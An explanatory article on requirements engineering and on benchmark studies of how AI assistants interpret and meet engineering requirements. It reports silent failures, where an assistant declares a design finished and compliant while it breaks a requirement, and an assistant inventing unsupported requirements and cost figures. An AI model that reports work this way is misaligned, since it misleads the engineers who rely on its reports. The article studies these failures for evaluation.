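# How reliably AI assistants interpret and keep track of engineering requirements

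## Requirements, and the ways they can be defective

In engineering, a requirement states what a finished product must do or a property it must have. Engineers have long written requirements for one another, and they now also give them to AI assistants, which are language models that answer a request with a calculation, the geometry of a part or a working program. Whether the result is useful depends on how the assistant interprets what the engineer wrote and whether it keeps to that interpretation through the rest of the work. Researchers have measured both, mostly in controlled experiments on mechanical design and software in 2025 and 2026. Their vocabulary long predates language models and comes from systems engineering and requirements engineering, the disciplines concerned with establishing what a product is for before anyone builds it.

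### From a need to a design

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to design a steel wall bracket that carries 2 kN at 200 mm with at most 0.5 mm of deflection. This request is a brief, a text in which a person states a task and its requirements. A brief is written to meet a need, which is what somebody wants to achieve. In this example, a workshop wants to hang a pump of about 200 kg on a wall, and the pump has to stay in line with a rigid pipe.

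The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2023) defines a need statement as an agreed expectation and a requirement statement as an agreed obligation. Engineers derive requirements from needs by analysis, and they make decisions as they do so. *System Requirements Definition* (Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan) gives the example of a coffee maker whose user needs the water to stop heating at the temperature she selected. The matching requirement obliges the machine to stop its heating function at the selected brew temperature, and a further requirement sets the choices at 96 °C and 100 °C, each within 2 °C. Someone had to choose these figures, in this case based on consumer surveys and safety regulations. For the pump, the corresponding requirement might be that it sinks no more than 0.5 mm once it hangs on the wall.

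A specification is more precise. According to *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), it gives the builder enough information to build the product without knowing anything more about its surroundings. Jackson was writing about software, but the idea applies to hardware too. A specification for the bracket could read, "With its wall plate clamped rigidly and 2 kN pulling straight down 200 mm from the plate, the bracket shall deflect no more than 0.5 mm at the load." A technician could test that on a bench without seeing the pump.

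The design is the answer to the specification, for instance a solid steel bar 20 mm wide and 32 mm high. For a straight bar with one end fixed and a load at the other, the deflection δ at the load is

δ = FL³ / (3EI), with I = bh³ / 12

where F is the force, L the distance from the wall to the load, and E the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus, 210 GPa for steel). I measures how well the cross-section resists bending; b is its width across the load and h its height along the load. The bar has an I of about 54,600 mm⁴ and deflects about 0.47 mm, so it passes. Because the height enters as a cube, as does the reach, small changes in either have large effects.

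### When a specification is good enough

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two computer scientists, worked out in the 1990s what has to hold between these statements. In words: the specification, together with facts about the world, must imply the requirement. In symbols:

W, S ⊢ R

S is the specification, R is the requirement, and W is the set of facts about the world the product goes into. (Jackson writes E for these facts, but in the bracket example E stands for Young's modulus.) For the bracket, W contains at least three claims: the pump pulls straight down with no more than 2 kN, its weight acts 200 mm from the wall, and the wall holds the plate still.

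The last of these matters more than it seems to, because the bar has a margin of only 0.035 mm, which a wall plate uses up by tilting a hundredth of a degree. If the plate tilts slightly more, the bracket still passes its bench test but the pump sinks too far. The bracket then meets its specification without satisfying the requirement, because a statement in W is false.

Jackson insists that R must follow from the listed statements alone, which is what the sign ⊢ means. If a reader has to supply "and the wall is rigid" from her own knowledge, the argument is incomplete. He rejects a plain "if W and S, then R" because that would be another claim about the world that needs its own support. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls the derivation of R a satisfaction argument and adds that the statements must be consistent with each other. Otherwise they would "satisfy" every requirement,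 because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Zave claims that the framework lets us determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. In practice, nobody can list every relevant fact. Jackson concedes that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, argues that every written problem statement is imperfect, that people think of new wishes as soon as they see a prototype, and that perfecting a specification can cost more than it saves. The condition still helps locate errors. When a product disappoints, either it does not satisfy S, S and W do not lead to R, W is false, or R was never what people needed.

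### Verification and validation

Engineers similarly distinguish verification, which is checking whether a design satisfies its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking whether those requirements capture what the people concerned need. Easterbrook divides each into two checks. In verification, engineers check that the product satisfies its specification, and that the specification satisfies the requirement if the stated facts hold. In validation, they check that they have found all the relevant requirements and facts. He considers verification objective, and possible to automate where the statements are precise enough. Validation always involves judgement about what is true of the real world, and two competent people may disagree.

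Sources use "validation" in slightly different ways. In NASA's *Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, it means trying the finished product in the setting where people will use it. Katz and colleagues also speak of validating the requirements themselves before any product exists, the sense that matters most for work with an assistant. In either sense, a product can pass verification and fail validation. NASA warns that this happens and usually leads to delay and extensive rework.

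Easterbrook illustrates the gap with an aircraft example that he credits to Jackson. The requirement is that reverse thrust works only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense this directly, so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if wheel sensors are pulsing. This assumes that the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Tests could show that the software follows its specification perfectly, yet reverse thrust could still fail to work on a wet runway, where the wheels may slide without turning. In September 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft touched down lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw, reverse thrust did not engage at first, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook counts the failure as one major factor among several, while van Lamsweerde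 says only that the false assumption about the wheels might have caused the accident.

### Four defects, shown on the bracket

Researchers deliberately write test briefs that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or infeasible. These defects are the opposites of four of the fifteen characteristics that INCOSE lists for well-formed needs and requirements.

A brief is **underspecified** when it leaves out a fact that the right design depends on. The bracket brief does not give the direction of the 2 kN load. If the load acts downward, the 20 by 32 mm bar deflects 0.47 mm, which is within the limit. If it acts sideways, for example because the pipe pushes along the wall, the bar bends about its weaker axis and deflects about 1.2 mm, more than twice the limit. A 30 mm square bar would deflect less than 0.4 mm in either direction but would use about 40 per cent more steel, and the engineer should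 decide whether that is worthwhile.

Every brief leaves things out. The bracket brief omits the paint colour, for example, but that doesn't affect deflection. Careful writers mark the gaps that do matter. Katz and colleagues describe the placeholders "to be determined", for a missing value, and "to be resolved", for a value in which the author has little confidence. The bracket brief uses neither placeholder, so a reader who assumes a vertical load may never notice that they have assumed anything.

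A statement is **ambiguous** when it has two or more readings, where a reading is one complete interpretation of a brief with every gap filled. For example, "200 mm" could be the reach from the wall to the load or the overall length of the bracket. If it is the overall length and the wall plate takes up 20 mm, the reach is only 180 mm, and a bar 29 mm high deflects 0.46 mm and passes. At a reach of 200 mm, the same bar deflects 0.62 mm and fails. INCOSE asks for wording that all intended audiences can interpret in only one way, so a statement can be ambiguous even when its author has only one meaning in mind.

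Requirements are **contradictory** when no design can satisfy all of them as written. Suppose the brief gives the rated load as 2 kN and an attached drawing gives it as 1.5 kN. One bracket cannot have both ratings. The 29 mm bar passes at the drawing's figure (0.47 mm) and fails at the brief's. Sizing the bar for the larger load would be safe here, but it would waste steel if the drawing is the later revision, and it would hide the disagreement from the person who could say which document is current. INCOSE lists consistency only as a characteristic of a set of requirements, which fits this case because each figure looks fine on its own.

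A requirement is **infeasible** when physics or the stated limits make it impossible to meet. If the brief also set a maximum height of 25 mm and the width stayed at 20 mm, the deflection under a vertical load would be about 0.98 mm. A stronger steel would not reduce it, because all common steels are about equally stiff, and neither would a different cross-section, because a solid bar already fills the permitted space. Finding this problem requires a calculation, whereas the conflict between the brief and the drawing can be found by comparing sentences.

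The solution is to change a requirement. Either widening the bar to 40 mm or halving the load would bring the deflection to 0.49 mm. According to van Lamsweerde, people can negotiate or weaken what they ask for, but not the facts about the world. Software requirements can also be impossible to meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to state exactly, but no program can do it with ordinary lift equipment, which can't detect which passenger pressed the button.

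### How an assistant receives requirements

A language model's training influences how it treats a gap in the requirements. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers first train the model to predict missing words in a very large body of text, then tune it on example answers and on people's rankings of its responses. If a requirement omits the load direction, a model trained this way can readily supply a plausible one, but nothing in the training ensures that it is the one the engineer had in mind.

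Requirements reach the model as text, and often as images. They may be in the prompt (the message that opens the job), in attached files, in later messages, or in a tool's output, as when a simulation program returns an error about a support. All of this has to fit into the model's context, the limited amount of material it can process at one time. If the drawing marked 1.5 kN never enters the context, the model cannot detect the contradiction. The model also continues without the note about a sideways load if that note came early in a long job and has since dropped out of the context.

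The software around the model, known as the harness, determines much of this. It assembles the context, gives the model tools, runs the code the model writes, returns the output to it, and shortens or discards older material when the context fills up. An assistant that uses tools and works through many steps in this way is called an agent. Because harnesses differ, two products built on the same model can treat the same brief differently.

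A harness can also add checks. In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) describe one for topology optimization, a computation that decides where a part needs material and where it can be hollow. The agent turns the brief into a structured specification of supports, loads, units and regions to keep solid or empty. The harness then applies thirteen fixed rules to detect faults such as a load that acts on nothing or supports that leave the part free to drift. A solver computes the design and produces a record of its numerical quality, and the harness logs every step. Yang and Wang state that no numerical record can recover a load direction that the brief left out. Given a vertical load, a solver will correctly report 0.47 mm for the bracket even if the pipe pushes in another direction.

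### Understanding, acting and reporting

When an assistant returns a bad bracket, the failure can lie in any of three abilities, and experimenters need different evidence for each.

Understanding a requirement means interpreting it correctly, or recognising that the brief does not settle how to interpret it. Researchers can test this before any design exists by comparing the assistant's specification with a reference interpretation or by examining the questions it asks. Asking a question does not always show understanding. An assistant that asks about the load direction when the brief already gives it has raised a false alarm, which means rejecting or questioning a brief that was sound and complete.

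An assistant acts on a requirement when the design it delivers satisfies that requirement. It may restate the 2 kN load and the 0.5 mm limit correctly and still return the 29 mm bar. A calculation or a test of the geometry or program itself can settle whether the design satisfies the requirement.

Whether a failure is reported depends on the assistant's closing message. If the assistant delivers the 29 mm bar and says that it deflects 0.62 mm, which exceeds the limit, the engineer knows the design has failed. If it says instead that the bracket is finished and meets every requirement, she may well hang the pump on the same bar. This second case is a silent failure, meaning a result that looks usable and is declared finished but breaks at least one requirement.

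## How often assistants meet requirements that are fully stated

Measuring the effect of a defective brief requires knowing how often an assistant succeeds with a sound one. Even if the bracket brief specified everything, including the load direction and wall stiffness, the assistant could still overlook a limit on page 90 of a customer's standard. It could also find the limit but wrongly judge that the 29 mm bar meets it, or judge other people's bars correctly but fail to produce one that complies.

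Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed procedure. The benchmarks below cover engineering design, most of it mechanical. SWE-Clar, a software experiment, includes a condition with complete requirements, and that condition is discussed under "How much clarifying questions improve the result".

### Finding a rule and judging a design against it

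*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of the time with 1,451 questions about the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design, build and race a car. Some questions included drawings and images of a real student car. GPT-4o, with the whole rulebook in its context, scored best on all six types of task.

| Task | What the model had to do | GPT-4o | Random answers |
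|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Quote a rule, given its number | 0.885 | 0.082 |
| Compilation | List every rule relevant to a term | 0.424 | 0.137 |
| Definition | Name a highlighted part | 0.540 | 0.358 |
| Presence | Say whether a named part is visible | 0.726 | 0.5 |
| Dimension | Judge a drawing against a rule about size | 0.825 | 0.5 |
| Functional performance | Judge material or test data against a rule | 0.938 | 0.5 |

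The first three rows give F1 scores, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gave. The last three give the share of yes-or-no questions the model answered correctly.

Many of the mistakes in finding rules were elementary. When GPT-4o quoted the wrong rule, it was often the neighbouring one. Its list of rules on aerodynamics left out three that contain the word "aerodynamic". It also had trouble matching the rulebook's terms to parts of the car. For the steering wheel, steering column and steering rack, it answered "impact attenuator" twice and "front hoop" once. When a simple search program supplied only the passages most similar to the question, GPT-4o's retrieval score fell to 0.186, in several cases because the relevant rule was not among those passages.

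The scores for judging compliance are higher, but they overstate the models' ability. Two thirds of the dimension questions show a compliant car, so a model that always answered yes would score 0.67. GPT-4o made some errors by reading one dimension when it should have added or subtracted two, and it once read 0.9 as 9. In the one functional question it got wrong, the drivers' weights broke the rule, but it ignored them and compared only the heights with the requirement.

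An assistant that has the right rule can still judge wrongly. Doris and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, excerpts that were certain to include the relevant rule. Its retrieval score rose from 0.112 to 0.699, but its score on the dimension questions rose only from 0.408 to 0.482. Newer models have long since replaced all five models tested, so these scores are out of date, but the distinction between finding a rule and judging by it is still useful.

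### Producing a design that complies

Producing a design, unlike judging one against a limit, means choosing values that satisfy all the limits at once. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine domains, including structures, control systems, robotics and analogue circuits. Its briefs come close to the baseline this section needs, because reviewers checked that each one was clear and complete, and each task has a reference design that meets every requirement, which shows that the task is feasible.

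The model returns its design as values or code, which a program feeds into a simulation. For a controller, the simulation might measure how far the output overshoots its target and how long it takes to settle. A design passes only if it meets all the performance requirements.

The best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4 per cent of its attempts. Results varied by domain. The best model reached 50 per cent in structures and 29 per cent in mechanical systems, and no model passed any analogue-circuit task. Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Of the tasks o3 solved at least once in three attempts, it solved only 61 per cent all three times.

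Guo and colleagues then labelled the errors in the failed answers of three models by hand, often giving one answer several labels. Constraint violations, where a design breaks a limit that the brief states, made up 25 to 36 per cent of the labels, depending on the model. Overreliance on memorised solutions, where the model reuses a textbook pattern without adapting it to the task, made up another 11 to 19 per cent. Missing domain knowledge accounted for nearly a third of the labels and invented content for about an eighth. Arithmetic errors made up no more than 9 per cent for any model.

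The models did much better with feedback. In a separate test on 71 of the tasks, they saw their previous designs and the simulation results before trying again. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60 per cent, but every model still failed on the analogue circuits.

### From one brief to a list of checks

This kind of scoring depends on turning a brief into conditions that a program can test. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for 50 briefs in a benchmark called Hephaestus-CCX. (CAD, or computer-aided design, is the making of digital models of parts.) One brief is for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, built from steel tube with an outside diameter of 25.4 mm, with gussets at its joints, tabs for the suspension and mounts for the engine. The frame must survive impacts of up to 6 g, a rollover and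 a 3.5 g bump at a wheel hub, and it must not buckle below 1.5 times the design load.

The brief becomes six requirements, of which these four are representative:

| Quantity | Limit | Where it applies | How the program checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside diameter of the main tubes | 25.4 mm | Whole design | Measures the model |
| Highest stress in the tubes | At most 246.7 MPa | Load cases 1 to 4 | Computes stresses |
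| Movement at the driver's helmet | At most 25 mm | Load cases 1 and 4 | Computes deflections |
| Load factor at first buckling | At least 1.5 | Load case 4 (rollover) | Computes buckling |

The last three checks use finite element analysis, which divides the frame into many small elements and computes how they deform together. The brief defines "survive" by two numerical limits. The stress limit is two thirds of 370 MPa, a usual figure for the stress at which this steel starts to deform permanently, so it probably includes a safety factor of 1.5. The helmet limit keeps the frame from bending too far into the driver's space. An engineer could reasonably have chosen other values, so Son and colleagues state the limits in their briefs instead of leaving the agent to guess them.

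In one study, eight configurations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each attempted 50 briefs. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement, and after one round of feedback from the solver, 1 of 400 did. On first attempts, the best configuration met about 20 per cent of the requirements on average. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts, a structured design plan and rendered views of the model it had built, and in later rounds the feedback included how far it had missed each check. By the end, it met 60.5 per cent of the requirements on average, and all of them on 9 of the 50 briefs.

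Three of those nine passes had little to do with engineering. The earlier versions mostly had the right physics, but the agent left out a mass value or a label that the checking program needed, such as the name of the surface where a load acts. The result of zero in 400 therefore makes the structures look worse than they were. Still, the instructions specified the delivery format, so leaving out a label did break a stated requirement.

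### Whether a mechanism performs its function

Unlike a frame, which mostly has to hold still, a mechanism has to move correctly, often through a sequence of operations. For *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built FunCADBench from 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, locks, a bicycle and an alarm clock. Each task fixes the functions the mechanism must perform but leaves the agent to choose how it works, which is why they call the requests underspecified. The alarm clock must run after winding, keep an alarm setting and ring at the set time, and stopping the alarm must not interrupt the timekeeping. The agent could choose a spring or a falling weight to drive it.

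Because these two clocks need different tests, a second agent decides for each design where to apply force and what to measure. It isn't allowed to change the design. A physics simulator runs the tests, and a program checks whether the mechanism performs every function and whether any parts overlap.

Using only the requirements and any checks they devised themselves, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 1 working mechanism out of 46 and xAI's Grok 4.6 produced 3. With access to a simulator, they produced 8 and 10, respectively. With the full harness, which tests every required function and returns detailed measurements of what failed, they produced 22 and 19. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did better than both with the full harness, but solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks.

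The alarm clock shows what the full harness adds. When Astra had only the simulator, it tested the clock's timekeeping for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never ran the whole sequence of setting, ringing and stopping, and in the clock it delivered, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. In another case, Fable's gripper passed Fable's own short test, but the harness required a second grasp. The workpiece had tipped over after the first release, so the gripper missed it and exerted no force, although the task required at least 10 N. After Fable widened the pads and the support and lowered the limit on the input force, the second grasp reached 14.4 N.

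These successes were in simulation, which used simplified models for some interactions, such as those between gear teeth. The agents could adjust some operating conditions within the task's limits. Astra also set up the final tests for every design, including its own.

### Editable models of the right shape

Engineers usually want a model they can reopen and change, with its sketches, dimensions and construction steps intact, not just a shape. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in 200 tasks for agents that operate FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. The agent sees screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions, normally for at most 100 steps. A program then inspects the saved file, and the task counts as a success only if every check passes.

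GPT-5.4 did best, with 17.5 per cent, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 16.0 per cent. One expert who went through the tasks once reached 87.0 per cent, missing 26 tasks. This shows that most of the tasks are manageable, but one person's score doesn't measure how much engineers differ.

In 73 of the 200 tasks, GPT-5.4 saved no output file. In another 43 the file had the wrong structure, and in 26 the agent had built the part by the wrong process. Dong and colleagues recorded incorrect geometry as the reason for failure in only 12. On a subset of 50 tasks, the same models worked from a command line instead of a graphical interface. Opus 4.8 passed 8 and GPT-5.4 passed 7, about the same rates as before, so the graphical interface was not the only obstacle. Wrong file structure became the most common failure, because the models' scripts tended to produce shapes that an engineer could not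 edit step by step.

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) also requires editable FreeCAD files, but agents write scripts and can earn partial credit. The benchmark, from the company gNucleus AI, has 60 tasks that start from text and 40 that start from an engineering drawing. One text describes a trussed plate with 86 named dimensions. The score combines how closely the CAD model's geometry matches a reference with how well the model matches the specified dimensions.

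Of 13 systems tested by late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 61.0 per cent. It averaged 84.7 per cent on the drawings, which implies about 45 per cent on the text tasks. Part of any shortfall may come from how the program measures dimensions. It takes 78 of the plate's 86 dimensions from the sketches and construction steps and 8 from the finished shape, so a plate that looks correct can lose credit if the program cannot find a dimension in those sketches or steps.

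### Why the scores do not form a ranking

These figures are not evidence that the rate rose from 17.5 to 61 per cent, or that one kind of design is three times as hard as another.

| Benchmark | How the assistant works | What the score rewards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngDesign | Returns values or code | All performance requirements, in simulation | 34.4% of attempts (o3) |
| CADWorld | Uses the screen, mouse and keyboard | All checks on the saved file | 17.5% of tasks (GPT-5.4) |
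| Hephaestus-CCX | Writes CAD code | All requirements, or the average share met | 9 of 50 briefs, or 60.5% on average (GPT-5.5, up to ten attempts) |
| FunCADBench | Writes CAD code and runs simulations | All functions, in simulation | 22 of 46 tasks (GPT-6 Astra, full harness) |
| Parametric CAD Bench v3 | Writes FreeCAD scripts | Likeness and dimensions, with partial credit | 61.0% on average (Opus 5.5) |

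Scores depend most on whether they give partial credit. If a design has six requirements and an independent 60 per cent chance of meeting each one, it meets all six only about 5 per cent of the time. In practice, failures tend to occur together because one missing label can fail several checks, but the gap is still wide. The same GPT-5.5 run scores 60.5 per cent with partial credit and 18 per cent when every requirement must be met. An engineer who wants to build the frame needs all the requirements met.

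A design can also meet its requirements without closely matching the reference. If the 20 by 32 mm bar were the reference for the wall bracket, Chen and colleagues would give the geometry of a 30 mm square bar a score of zero, because one of its overall dimensions differs from the reference by more than 10 per cent. Yet the square bar meets the deflection limit whether the load acts downward or sideways. Their scoring is reasonable for their own tasks, which specify the dimensions, but it would be unfair for a brief that states only a load and a deflection limit.

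The assistants also had different models, harnesses and numbers of attempts. Grok solved 19 of the FunCADBench tasks in a single attempt, and 36 when given up to eight attempts and the records of earlier ones. The age of the models also matters, since FunCADBench and Parametric CAD Bench v3 include models from September 2026, while CADWorld and Hephaestus-CCX tested their predecessors.

### Misreading a requirement or failing to carry it out

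Some of these failures are clearly reading errors. GPT-4o quoted the wrong rule, overlooked the drivers' weights and confused the steering with the impact attenuator. Giving a memorised solution is also a reading error if the model answered a familiar problem instead of the stated one. Astra's clock is partly a reading error, because Astra tested the individual functions but not the requirement that they work together.

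Other failures concern execution. An agent that alternates between the same two buttons until it runs out of steps may have fully understood the task. Fable's first gripper failed because of how the workpiece landed, which Fable could not have predicted from the request. Miscalculations and most gaps in domain knowledge are also execution failures.

Constraint violations, one of the two largest categories in EngDesign, could be errors in interpreting a requirement or in the engineering work that follows. If an assistant returns the 29 mm bar, it may have overlooked the 0.5 mm limit or tried to meet it and got the deflection wrong. The finished bar is the same in both cases. Dong and colleagues deliberately leave the cause open when their records don't establish it. None of the four benchmarks from 2026 reports a separate score for the assistant's interpretation, so their results can't be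 used to distinguish the two kinds of error.

The feedback experiments offer indirect evidence that execution accounts for a large share of the failures. In FunCADBench, Grok solved 8 tasks when the harness reported only whether the simulated tests had passed, and 19 when it also returned the measurements. The request was the same both times. GPT-5.5's average on Hephaestus-CCX also rose sharply once the reports included the size of each shortfall. Knowing that it missed a limit by 3 mm would help an agent less if it had misunderstood the limit. The evidence is ambiguous, however, because a detailed report also repeats the requirement and identifies the relevant part of the design, which can also correct a misreading.

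## What assistants do when a requirement is missing or ambiguous

The bracket brief doesn't state the direction of the 2 kN load or give enough information to infer it. An assistant can respond to such a gap in four ways.

- It can guess silently. It assumes that the load acts downward, returns the 20 by 32 mm bar and reports that the bracket is finished.
- It can guess and say so. It returns the same bar with a note that the bar passes under a downward load and would fail under a sideways one.
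- It can ask which way the load acts before it designs anything.
- It can decline, explaining that it cannot size the bar without the direction.

A wrong guess does much less harm when the assistant discloses it. An engineer who knows about the pipe can read the note and correct the design in a minute, but if the guess is silent, she may not find out until the pump has moved. If the assistant asks a question instead, she has to reply, and she loses a night of work if she left the agent running while she slept. Declining is a good response when she wants a figure that nothing in the brief supports, but not when all that's missing is a paint colour.

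Only one of the experiments below counts the questions that agents ask unprompted, and none measures how often assistants disclose their assumptions. A program that tests only the finished part or code gives a guess the same score whether or not the assistant disclosed it.

### Inventing requirements

An assistant can fill a gap with a requirement that nobody stated. Topcu and colleagues studied this using Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that the US Defense Acquisition University created for teaching systems engineering. They divided Bulldog's documents, written by a team of experts, into 52 passages of a paragraph or two. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude write each passage from a general description of the vehicle and its missions.

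The MAUVE algorithm scored how closely the models' text resembled the experts', from 0 to 1. With the first two versions of the prompts, every model scored almost zero. The third version, which mainly added a limit on the length of each answer, raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.99. Two people then compared the highest-scoring set, Claude's, with the experts' passages, and a third combined their findings. They found three recurring faults in the content, even though the wording was very similar.

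Topcu and colleagues call one of these failures premature requirements definition. Claude and human experts each wrote passages for a document that should state needs, not requirements. Under the environmental attribute, the experts wrote that the vehicle must comply with US environmental regulations and the treaties the country has signed. Claude wrote that it shall operate from -20 to +60 °C and withstand sandstorms, rain, snow and fog. Nothing in the prompt supports those temperatures. An engineer who accepted them might pay for cooling that nobody needs, or fail to ask whether the vehicle will ever work at -30 °C. On 35 questions of this kind, more than half of Claude's answers contained "shall" statements without proper support.

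In the same example, the experts took "environmental" to mean protecting the environment, while Claude took it to mean the conditions in which the vehicle operates. Claude's reading was defensible, although the figures were not. Topcu and colleagues concede that their prompt was fairly vague and that Claude's reading matches a Defense Department definition.

Another fault was giving numerical estimates without a basis. Claude set the maximum cost of one vehicle at $383 million, where the experts set it at $0.60 million. In answer to a separate prompt, it set the maximum cost of buying and running the whole fleet at $25 million, about one-fifteenth of its figure for a single vehicle. The experts' figure for the fleet was $3,500 million.

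Claude also tended to overspecify, adding broadly relevant demands that the mission didn't call for. For logistics, the experts required the vehicle to be available more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas Claude required it to operate for 96 hours without resupply. Elsewhere, Claude required the vehicle to mitigate the loss of "all protected items", which no test could verify.

The set-up encouraged some of this. Many prompts demanded specific limits, but the description gave no costs from which the model could have derived its own figure or the experts'. The model also had instructions to write as an engineer with over 30 years of experience, to be verbose and to avoid phrases such as "as an AI language model", which may have discouraged it from warning that a number was a guess. The study covers one fictional vehicle and examines only Claude's answers closely. Topcu and colleagues note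 that more capable models had replaced all three by publication, and they leave open how far the findings still apply. The study can therefore help engineers recognise invented requirements, but not estimate how often a current assistant will produce them.

### One brief, several readings

When a statement is ambiguous, an assistant can choose a reading without inventing anything, and it may choose a different one next time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured this with Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 small programming tasks. They count a requirement R as ambiguous only if two plausible interpretations of it, I and I′, lead to programs that behave differently:

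F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x) for at least one input x

where F_I(x) is the output that interpretation I calls for. Differences in programming style therefore don't count. Yang and colleagues took clear tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each one in four ways.

| Type of ambiguity | Example | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (a word) | Keep the strings that contain a given "pattern" | The pattern is literal text | The pattern is a search expression with wildcards |
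| Syntactic (the grammar) | Sort the list and return the unique elements in "it" | Elements of the sorted list: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Elements of the original list: 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 |
| Semantic (a phrase) | Remove "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | Drop every repeated number: 1, 3, 5 | Keep one of each: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Vagueness (a missing detail) | Return the product of the digits of 3526 | Odd digits only: 15 | All digits: 180 |

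The last type is underspecification. People checked all the rewritten versions of 328 core tasks (two sets of 164). The remaining tasks had only automated checks.

Six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 each wrote five programs for each version of each task. For five of the models, Yang and colleagues reported a conflict rate, the share of program pairs that give different results on at least one test. For example, if three of the five programs keep one copy of a repeated number and the other two remove all copies, six of the ten pairs conflict and the rate is 60 per cent.

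On the core set from the HumanEval+ benchmark, GPT-4's conflict rate rose from 14.09 per cent with the clear wording to 28.29 per cent with the ambiguous wording. Qwen-2.5-Coder's rose from 5.67 to 22.07 per cent, and Claude 3.5's from 16.83 to 21.16 per cent. When the researchers pooled the programs of all five models, the rate rose from 30.60 to 36.45 per cent on this set and from 51.04 to 57.28 per cent on the other core set.

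Those levels include conflicts caused by ordinary programming mistakes, which occur even when the task is clear, so the increase is the better measure of ambiguity. Agreement between several attempts is weak evidence of a correct reading, because all five programs can be based on the same misreading.

Ambiguity also reduced the share of programs that passed the original tests, by an average of 7.22 percentage points. GPT-4 skews this average because it lost 28 to 31 points on the second core set with every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Different types of ambiguity are unlikely to have such similar effects on only one model, so something else about the rewritten prompts or the set-up may have contributed.

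A description of a part can be ambiguous in the same way. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, gave four models 13 descriptions of parts and had a program measure the resulting geometry. One described an L-bracket with a 60 by 40 mm base and an upright wall 8 mm thick. The wall could stand within the base's footprint, making the bracket 40 mm deep overall with 32 mm of clear surface in front of the wall, or outside it, making the bracket 48 mm deep with 40 mm of clear surface.

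Either bracket could be useless to someone who needed the other. Only the shallower one fits in a recess 45 mm deep, and only the deeper one has room for a sensor with a foot 36 mm deep.

The grading program required a depth of 40 mm. Rodrigues and colleagues defend this because engineers normally dimension the legs of an angle bracket from the outer corner to the tip. The description also called the height of the upright leg an "overall height", which suggests that the depth is an overall figure too. But a practising mechanical engineer who scored a sample of parts without seeing the program's results took the depth to be 48 mm. This engineer was a co-author of the paper but had written neither the descriptions nor the grading program.

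The engineer and the program disagreed on 14 of 81 parts, and 10 of the 14 were L-brackets. Excluding the L-bracket task raised agreement from 82.7 to 93.5 per cent. Of the 13 L-brackets that the program had counted as silent failures, the engineer passed nine. Whether those nine were failures depends on what the person who wrote the description wanted.

Five silent failures remained in a version of the experiment where the models had to review the measured dimensions of their final part before declaring it finished. Three of the five were L-brackets. If a model has taken the depth to be 48 mm, a measurement of 48 mm matches that interpretation, so the review doesn't reveal the error.

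### Missing goals and missing constraints

The consequences of a gap depend heavily on what is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of information across 48 computer tasks, such as preparing a sales report, scheduling a meeting or setting file permissions. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information needed to produce it, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do. Each task has a full brief and six defective versions, each with one kind of information either ambiguous or missing.

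Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and GLM-5.3) each worked in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each model ran every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each. A program checked whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it complied with all the original constraints, including those the defective brief left out. A run had to pass both checks to count as a success. Agents could ask questions but received no answers.

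With the full brief, agents completed the task in 77.0 per cent of runs, complied in 98.7 per cent and succeeded in 76.5 per cent. The defective versions gave these results, in per cent of runs:

| What was defective | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
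| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

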